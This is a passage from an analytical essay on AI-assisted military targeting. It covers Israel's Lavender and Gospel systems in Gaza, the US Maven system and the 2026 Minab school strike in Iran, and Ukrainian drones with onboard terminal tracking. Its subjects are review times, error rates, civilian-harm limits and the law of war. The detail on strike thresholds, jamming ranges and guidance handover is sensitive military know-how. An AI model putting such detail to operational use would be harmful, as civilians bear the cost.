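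| Estimating civilian harm | The file gives an expected number of deaths | Specialists assess each strike using all reasonably available information |
| Approving the strike | Officers may attack if the number is within the current limit | A commander weighs the military advantage against the harm in each case |

The army does not dispute that software sped up the work. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the new machine produced 100 in a day. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) reports that Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014.

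Israel's air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in the 2014 war and ten days in the 2021 war. Slow target production had therefore unintentionally limited the bombing. In 2023 the army used up its pre-war list within days, but software could refill it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, including over 3,500 in the two weeks after a truce broke down. Strikes in those two weeks still averaged about 250 targets a day.

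### Twenty seconds and one error in ten

The most widely quoted claims about human review of targets come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of the Lavender system. The officers said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man. The officers also knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

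All six sources were anonymous. Abraham said on the podcast that a point resting only on testimony needs at least three sources, and often has four or five. +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two outlets' reports are not independent. Some of the claims have stronger outside support than others. The Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians, and Kochavi had described the pace of target production on the record. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of their own work. Andersin quotes the officer as spending that long "at this stage", so other checks may have followed.

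The army calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to break the law. It says that nobody may rely on Lavender alone to identify a person as a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who likewise consider the software "a very preliminary" part of the process.

Both accounts could be true, because the army describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. Hawley found the same gap between procedure and practice among Patriot crews. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would show which account is closer to normal practice, but the army's statement includes neither figure.

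According to Ynetnews, citing the Guardian, officers checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found them 90% accurate, and the army then approved the system's extensive use. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

The accuracy measured in the system's test may not have held. Suppose that Gaza has two million people, of whom 30,000 are militants, and that the system finds every militant but also marks 0.2% of everyone else. Its list would include about 3,900 people wrongly marked as militants, or 12% of the total. If the army lowered the threshold so that the system marked 1% of everyone else, that number would rise to 19,700, or 40%. Because civilians far outnumber militants, a small change in the threshold can make a list that passed its test much less accurate.

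Andersin reports that the army widened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that police and civil defence workers ended up on the list. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that anyone was correcting the model while it was in use. Checking a target's sex would not have helped much. It would catch cases where a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but miss every man the system had marked by mistake.

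### Three causes of civilian harm

People who blame AI for the deaths in Gaza often fail to distinguish between looser limits on bystander deaths, faster production of targets and weaker review. Their effects differ in a hypothetical campaign where an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of one bystander each, or 100 in total. If the army loosens its limits and the average rises to four, 400 bystanders die. If software then triples the number of strikes, 1,200 die. If 10% of the 300 targets are civilians misidentified as militants, their deaths bring the civilian total to 1,230. A perfect identity check would cancel those 30 strikes and save 150 people, or 12% of the total. The other 1,080 would still die in strikes that the limits allowed on correctly identified militants.

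The evidence for looser limits in Gaza is the strongest, because the Times saw documents and the army confirmed that its rules had changed. Two strikes against Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, allow a rough comparison. Before the army attacked his house in 2014, it telephoned the neighbours and fired a small warning shot at the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and killed him and 20 members of his extended family. The army had known who he was for years, so the difference can be explained without new software or a hasty identity check.

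The monitoring group Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, and at least 2,040 in total (*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*). Some of the dead were presumably militants, and a strike can kill more people than its planners expected. Still, if the army had estimated their effects correctly, many of these strikes would probably have been unacceptable under the old limits.

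Faster target production clearly gave the army more targets, but nobody can say how many of the deaths it caused. The army had already used Gospel to help build its target list before the war, so AI targeting has no clear start date. About half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls power targets, mainly high-rises and public buildings. +972's sources said the army hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The army had attacked such buildings since 2014, several years before it first used Gospel in an operation, though the software may have helped it find more of them.

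The effect of weaker review is the hardest to measure because there is no public count of the people whom the army killed in the mistaken belief that they were militants. Review also covers the estimate of how many civilians are near a target. The Times found that officers often based this estimate on phone activity across a wide area, whereas in earlier operations they had tracked the particular building. A stricter limit on civilian deaths does little good if the estimate is badly wrong. For example, if three-quarters of a district's phones had gone, this method might put 10 people in a building that normally housed 40. If relatives had moved in from elsewhere and 60 people were there, a limit of 20 would allow the strike, which would kill three times that number.

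In November the army lowered the limit and reduced the bombing at the same time, so a fall in deaths could have come from either change. On the podcast, Abraham, who has done more than anyone to publicise Lavender, blamed not only AI but also the higher limits and the practice of attacking people at home. The Associated Press had found that about 89% of those killed in strikes on family homes in 2014, long before Lavender became known, were unarmed residents. Just Security lists further possible causes, including Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians and its tunnels under their houses.

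In 2025, +972 reported that an internal Israeli intelligence database implied that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers deaths from every cause, including ground fighting, so it does not show how much any one cause contributed.

### How much of the haste was necessary

Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped some 250. A senior officer told the Times that the army believed Israel faced an existential threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which meant letting more officers approve them. The army also feared that Hezbollah would invade from Lebanon and had to divert large forces to that border.

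For the first hours, this is a good argument. Gunmen were killing people in Israeli towns, and an officer who saw a vehicle carrying more fighters towards the border, or a rocket crew about to fire, could not wait for a general's approval. This time pressure was inherent, and predelegation is a sensible response to it.

The military value of speed doesn't explain the attacks on junior militants at home. The officers said that most of these houses had no military activity in them, and that the army chose them because people are easier to find at home. If a man sleeps at the same address every night, an attack on him can wait a day. Once Where's Daddy? reports his return, the army has little time to act, because he may leave again an hour later and civilians may come and go. But an analyst can check whether he is a militant days before that.

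The army probably had enough people to check each name more thoroughly. Its targeting centre had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 100 of them had worked 10 hours a day for the first six weeks, they could have spent 68 minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one person could have got through the whole list in 206 hours. Many analysts were busy with troops, hostages and Lebanon, and not all of them could judge an intercepted call in Arabic. This reduced the time available for each name, but probably still left far more than 20 seconds.

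Much of the pressure to work quickly came from superiors. An officer in the targeting centre told +972 in 2023 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another intelligence officer, quoted by Ynetnews, described constant pressure to provide more targets. Amoroso and colleagues use the reports from Gaza as their main example of induced time pressure.

A +972 investigation of November 2026, as retold in Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), suggests that the pressure may have started at the very top. It reports that about 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi replied that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu answered that he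 did not care about targets and wanted the army to bomb everything it could. If the account is accurate, a political leader used his control to remove a check that the army was still applying, which would weaken the case for expecting decisions at the highest level to slow a war down.

The military benefit of this speed is uncertain. Two weeks into the bombing, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military wing did not appear to have suffered significant harm. By the truce of late November, Gaza's authorities had counted 14,800 dead, while the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. On those figures, militants were between 7% and 20% of the dead, although the authorities' count missed some who died in tunnels. Hezbollah did not invade Israel, and the scale of the bombing may have helped to deter it, but there is no way to know whether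 a slower campaign would have deterred it equally well.

### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of war binds anyone who plans or decides on an attack, so a major newly authorized to risk 20 civilian lives has the same duties as a general. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives, and must presume that a person is a civilian if in doubt. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to do excessive harm to civilians. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they expected. Israel has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules, but the core rules bind every state as customary law.

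Someone about to approve a strike on a suspected militant's house therefore has to ask what evidence shows he is a militant, who else is inside, and how much military advantage his death would bring. They also have to ask whether a smaller bomb would be enough, or whether he could be attacked while away from his family. Nobody can answer these questions in 20 seconds without relying on work others have already done properly.

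A limit of 20 can support this reasoning or replace it. Officers who treat it as a ceiling can't approve a strike that endangers 21 people, and must still decide whether killing a junior militant justifies endangering 15, or even one. But the limit can also serve as permission to approve any strike that falls within it, without that judgment. A source described this second practice to +972, saying that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" let officers attack any target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. The army says that its procedures forbid approving strikes by category and require a separate assessment of each one.

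The law gives officers considerable discretion over what is feasible, and lack of time can be a valid excuse. Andersin argues that checking a target's sex can never satisfy the duty of distinction. That seems right when the target is a man asleep at home whose file an analyst could have studied the day before. It is less obvious for a soldier under fire, who may have no other information. A deadline that exists only because a commander wanted more targets by the evening should not excuse that commander, who could have changed it.

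Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice described by the officers breached the duty to take precautions. They also argue that an army which uses a system with a known 10% error rate accepts that it will almost certainly hit people it may not attack, and so breaches the rules of distinction and proportionality too. The second argument goes too far as it stands, because the law does not forbid every campaign in which some mistakes are inevitable. Even an army that was wrong only 1% of the time would expect about 150 mistakes in 15,000 strikes. The argument about precautions is stronger because the army could have looked at the evidence before it bombed the house.

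Other lawyers and researchers have since criticised the design of the system itself. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

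Ben Daniel's argument points to a weakness in reviewing strikes one at a time, even when the reviewers are careful. Proportionality compares the harm and advantage of a particular attack, so 15,000 attacks could each pass the test while the total destruction far exceeded what anyone had decided to accept. Somebody senior has to keep track of the total, and the cap of 500 civilians a day, however grim, had at least set a limit on it. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. That question depends largely on intent, and review times alone cannot answer it.

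## The first day of the US campaign against Iran in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With the help of decision-support software, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about twice Israel's daily average in the first five days of its Gaza campaign. That morning, at least one American missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The published evidence only partly supports the explanation that a machine picked targets too quickly for anyone to check them. The school seems to have come from a list that people had compiled over many years, and people ignored a warning that the software carried.

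### From sensor data to a strike order

The US military finds targets and plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the armed forces were collecting far more images than they could look at. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images.

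Maven first brings the data together. In 2024 Central Command's version showed data from 179 sources on one map. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst checks the label. Once a user selects the target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft or missiles by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

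Suppose a drone films a lorry with a long tube on its back. A vision model marks it as a missile launcher, an analyst confirms that it isn't a fuel tanker, the algorithm suggests a fighter eight minutes away, and an officer chooses that fighter and orders the strike. Each of these three human decisions could involve careful thought or just a click. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

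Analysts can question language models in plain English, have them summarise documents, and ask them to look for patterns across thousands of detections. The model used in the Iran campaign was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

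Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. That risk is probably greater with language models than with computer vision. An analyst can see whether a vision system has drawn its yellow box around a tanker, but has to read the source documents to catch a bad summary, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

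### What the speed figures measure

CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two figures almost certainly measure different things. The tenfold gain is probably in how quickly staff can find and prepare new targets. It can't be in how many targets US forces can hit if they managed nearly half as many strikes a day in 2003 without Maven.

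An anonymous official, whom CSIS quotes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it five times faster again. Starting from 100 targets a day, that would mean 1,000 and then 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same book for a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. The rate US forces reached in Iran was far lower.

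The best-known figure on staffing comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. But the exercises had no real enemy trying to deceive the sensors, and the comparison doesn't show how often either cell was wrong.

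A smaller staff can still give targets as much thought as a larger one. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a 10-hour day, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent gathering data, the same analyst would have more than five hours for analysis. Maven could therefore make human review much better if commanders use the time it saves to examine each target more closely, but they could instead use it to strike more targets or employ fewer analysts.

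### How long a reviewer might have had

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because reviewers work in parallel. Twenty people working 12 hours each have a total of 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target.

The pace later fell. According to the White House figures that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 320 a day after the first day. Some days were busier than others, but at 300 to 500 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have had 29 to 48 minutes for each.

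The number of reviewers is not public, and many of the first day's targets were probably ready before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, with thousands of people gathering the intelligence and military lawyers scrutinising the results. Reviewers would normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 people had divided the first 1,000 targets among themselves over three weeks of planning, they would have had about five hours for each.

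A government that chooses when to start a war should be able to review its first day's targets better than later ones. The Minab school had stood in the same place for years, whereas later targets are more likely to be things that a drone has just found and that may soon move.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of their base. The missile struck during the school day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Most of what is known therefore comes from satellite images and anonymous officials.

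Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, and counts of the children among them vary more, from about 120 to 168. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) gave a toll of at least 175, including about 120 children, which would make this the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

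The timeline below draws on the senators' letter, satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026), the local governor's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and CNN's reporting, including Cohen's in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up between the school building and the base |
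| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school, using a tool with no link to the main target database |
| Later years | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the database |
| Shortly before the war | Senior commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence on possible targets is years old |
| 28 February, about 10:45 a.m. | The missile hits the school, about an hour after the bombing began |
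| Within a week | An initial damage assessment indicates that the United States was responsible |
| April | The investigating officer submits a report to Central Command |
| Late November | The Pentagon has still not released the findings |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, so they may already have shown a building separate from the base. If so, the usual explanation that the intelligence was simply out of date may be incomplete, because either nobody noticed the fence or nobody corrected an even older database entry.

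No public account names the person who approved the target. Under US doctrine, military commanders decide whether to strike, and CNN's sources said senior commanders approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. A general from outside Central Command investigated the school strike. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a US official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved many people. The same month, President Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

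### A faulty list and a skipped check

Albergotti blames the people who built the target list. On this account, speed had little to do with the mistake, because it had been in the database since long before anyone was under time pressure. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that some target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

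A slower campaign that relied on the same entry would have hit the same school. The entry described a naval building, so rereading it for five hours would not have revealed that the building was full of children.

In July, CNN reported a larger role for haste. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. US doctrine includes an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this process on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

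Both explanations can be true, since the old list could have caused the error and haste could have kept anyone from catching it. A reviewer who followed the warning and looked for newer information would have had a good chance of finding it in well under an hour. Recent satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Albergotti.

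There also seems to have been time to update the target information. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says that analysts could not update all of it before the attack, but the senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had carried a warning and each had needed an hour's work, twenty analysts working 12-hour days would have finished in less than two days. Commanders could have left any sites still unchecked off the first day's list.

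The best argument for not waiting is that the Guards' navy was a top target, and its crews could have left the base as soon as the war started. That is a good reason to strike a naval base in the first hour, but not to leave its entry on the target list unchecked in the weeks before. Washington chose the date of the attack, so it created most of the time pressure itself.

CNN's sources are anonymous, and some may want to shift blame from the intelligence agencies to the commanders. The unpublished report could also lead to different conclusions. But the senators' letter and the Los Angeles Times describe failures in the database, while CNN describes the bypassed warnings, so both accounts could be true.

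Staff cuts may also have made a check less likely. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, by Rafi Schwartz in The Week, cites NPR as reporting that Central Command had only one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war began. Under Biden, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people across the department for such work, according to Lawfare, which describes the school strike as the kind of mistake they were hired to prevent. A larger team might still have missed this entry among thousands, but people assigned to look for schools are more likely to find one than target planners are.

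### Whether AI was involved

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. Klare quotes The New York Times' report that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while planners would have selected a known base in advance. He thinks AI might have prevented the strike, because computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers would have needed to notice something odd before requesting a comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

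Other accounts give AI a larger part. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes suggested in media reports. These accounts could be reconciled if Maven took an existing database entry and ranked it alongside other targets. The software would then have passed on a human mistake rather than making one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that mistakes often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI that only copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error.

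Automation bias also fits this case poorly, because the commanders in 2026 overrode a correct warning in their own software, while the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong. The commanders may have seen too many such warnings. If most entries in an old database carry the same warning, a commander can learn little from it about which ones are dangerous. Harold Brown had a similar fear in 1980, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

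Some targeting experts hope to add an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. This would help only if it flagged few enough sites for people to examine them all, and if commanders could not dismiss the flags as easily as they dismissed the earlier warnings. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in November, lists what legislators should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI for targeting and its protections for civilians.

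### The final decision and the power to correct it

On 11 March, the day news broke of the preliminary finding on Minab, Cooper praised AI tools that let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, Newswav reported. On 16 September witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

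Cooper and the witnesses could both be right. According to published accounts, people approved the strike on Minab, so Cooper's statement held on the day the school was hit. He was describing a human in the loop, while the witnesses were asking for something closer to meaningful human control. That standard requires adequate information about the target area, and if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had been told in a message that they lacked it. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

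Feldstein told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review intelligence and confirm that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. This argument is stronger for launchers found during a war than for a building on a list that planners had held for years. At Minab, a rule giving every reviewer 15 minutes would have made no difference unless it also required them to check information newer than the database.

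Lewis thought the biggest risk was that no one would check the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine made the decision. The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages, and Cohen reports that it completed the first two within a week. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Sources also told CNN that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

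An independent inquiry is better for deciding who was at fault, but it is slow. If other entries in the database had the same defect, the people approving strikes needed to know within days. By 8 April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets. Commanders could have ordered a check of every old entry as soon as they knew what had gone wrong, without waiting to decide whom to blame.

### What the fast opening achieved

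The first day's attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Speed is useful against such a target because a leader who hears that war has begun can leave a known address. It also helps against air defences, whose crews can move or hide their equipment after the first explosions. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets in the first 38 days. Klare writes that US officers also valued how quickly Maven could choose new targets, because this gave Iran less time to rebuild what it had lost.

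The 1,450 industrial targets were less urgent, because a factory will still be there a few days later. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets could escape or shoot back, US forces could have struck those that day and the other 600 over the next two days, at 300 a day. Twenty reviewers would then have had 36 minutes for each urgent target and 48 for each of the rest. The delay could have given Iran time to move machinery out of some factories, and pilots would have had to fly on more days, but two days is a short time in a war that was still going on nine months later.

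The opening attack did not bring a quick victory. By late November, Khamenei's son was leading Iran, which was still striking US forces in the region and attacking the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper told Washington in July that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Faster software can help a force strike the targets on its list sooner and add new ones, but it cannot increase the military value of those that remain.

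Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The war partly supports his view, since more than 13,000 strikes did not make Iran give up. But the fast opening may still have been useful, because a slower one might have left Iran with more missiles and led to more American deaths. The advantage of surprise came mainly from striking leaders and weapons before they could move, and hitting the Minab site that morning added nothing to it.

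## Junior commanders and drones in Ukraine since 2022

Unlike the United States in its war with Iran, Ukraine did not choose when its war began. When Russia invaded in February 2022, both Moscow and Washington thought Kyiv could fall within days. In the first months, Ukraine's army left many decisions to junior officers. Later it let software aboard drones finish attacks that a pilot had begun. Senior commanders seem to have lost little control by delegating to junior officers, and may even have gained some. Letting a drone finish an attack, however, can leave no one able to cancel it.

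### How mission command works

In mission command, a senior commander sets the aim of an operation and its limits, and subordinates choose the means. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to 19th-century Prussia, where armies had become too fast and too spread out for one headquarters to direct a battle. John Boyd, who described the decision cycle, compared the German version to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom in how to do it.

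A brigade commander might tell a company to keep an armoured column from crossing a river before dark, without firing on the village beside the bridge. The company commander can mine the road, ambush the column or blow up the bridge. If the column turns towards a ford, the company can follow at once, because its aim hasn't changed. A company with detailed orders to wait at the bridge would have to ask first. If the answer took 40 minutes, a column driving at 15 kilometres an hour would cover 10 kilometres in that time.

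The brigade commander in this example has no say in where the mines go, but still controls what the company is trying to achieve and what it must not hit.

### Did it help in the first months?

The Irish Times' *Ukraine's battlefield agility pays off in war with Russia* (2022) described company and even platoon commanders adapting their tactics to what they found. Ukraine had adopted mission command after the fighting in Donbas began in 2014, and American, British and Canadian forces had trained its troops. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former defence minister, told Fortune (2022) that Ukraine handed decisions to the lowest possible level, "exactly the opposite" of Russian practice.

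Small Wars Journal's *What National Culture Teaches Us About Mission Command* reports that Russian commanders followed orders to bypass Ukrainian strongpoints even when this caused heavy casualties and made their task harder. It also reports that many generals died because they had moved close to the front to direct their troops. If this is right, the generals had ample formal authority but had to risk their lives to use it.

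The evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Zagorodnyuk was defence minister in 2019 and 2020, while the reforms were under way, so he had reason to credit them. *Mission command*, a sceptical essay by Tooze, quotes the Financial Times making the argument in the same words as the Irish Times, so those two articles are the same report. Ukraine was also defending its own territory against an enemy that expected a quick win, and a more centralised army might have done well against that plan too.

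Ukraine's army was not uniformly decentralised either. *Ukraine's army must shed its Soviet legacy*, a commentary reposted by Almendron, describes a "culture war" between officers who embrace mission command and others who keep to top-down Soviet habits, and argues that it hurts the army's performance. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (December 2025), the chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces said that mission command still needed time, education and a new type of officer to take root, so the army can't have fully practised it in 2022.

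Junior commanders may have had some of their early freedom because headquarters above them were missing. Militarnyi's *On the Organisation of Command and Control*, an insider's account, describes urgent efforts in 2022 to bring back army corps, a level of command that Ukraine had given up. One government official dismissed the idea as "a Soviet relic". A battalion commander with nobody above to coordinate neighbouring units has freedom of action, but Boyd's contract also requires a superior whose intent guides how that freedom is used.

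Mission command therefore probably helped where units had practised it, though nobody can say how much. The contrast with Russia does show that central control can give commanders little control over the result when their orders no longer fit the situation.

### Why drones got onboard tracking

By September 2026 drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Its pilot steers it by live video, usually over a radio link that a jammer can drown out with noise.

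CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why the link between pilot and drone tends to fail as the drone nears its target. Russian units put small jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, and without a link it will probably miss. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working video feed may arrive two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

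Onboard tracking lets a drone reach its target despite jamming. The pilot marks the target from outside the jammed area, and a small computer on the drone follows it with a camera and steers the rest of the way. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its module costs about $50 to $100. Pilots hand over the steering because the enemy cuts the link, and a commander can't restore it by waiting. The reason for delegation in Gaza was different, since commanders there demanded more targets.

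Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't jam, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, so it doesn't work for one that attacks a fuel convoy 150 kilometres behind the front.

### One strike from launch to impact

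The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses, and jammers had already defeated two attempts to hit it. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with onboard tracking, toward the warehouses. His navigator, Bober, compared the video with a digital map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the result, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt anyone.

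The table combines that attack with CSIS's description of VGI-9, a widely used guidance system.

| Step | With a working link | If the link fails at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew choose the area, check the intelligence and enter a code to enable targeting | Nothing changes, because the drone is still on the ground |
| Flight to the area | The pilot steers and can turn back | The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone |
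| Search | The crew look for a target and check it | They can't see or choose one |
| Lock-on | This is the last moment to choose the target | The pilot can't lock on |
| Final dive | The pilot can watch, adjust the aim slightly and, on some systems, take back control | Nobody can check or cancel |

With a good link, a person may be able to call off the attack until just before impact. The New York Times watched a test pilot do this several times with Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The drone dived at a moving car by itself, and the pilot took over just before it would have hit. In a jammed area, the crew can't cancel once the link drops, and they can't predict when that will happen, so they should treat lock-on as their last reliable chance to call off the attack.

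Better technology lets the drone take over from its pilot earlier. The first Underdog modules took over 400 metres from the target, and the fifth version, in summer 2025, could do so from 2,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, the time between the pilot's last sure chance to decide and the explosion grows from 20 seconds to 100. Taking over earlier makes the drone much harder to jam, but it also leaves enough time for a family to walk up to the lorry being targeted.

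A tracking drone, like an artillery shell, can't be recalled. Nobody calls shells autonomous, but a shell goes where the gun was pointed, whereas the drone follows a moving target. If the software confuses a target lorry with a bus that passes in front of it, the drone may follow the bus. The Underdog test used only one vehicle in an open field, so it couldn't show how often this would happen.

### Hit rates and numbers

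Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from interviews, and the manufacturers had a commercial interest in the technology.

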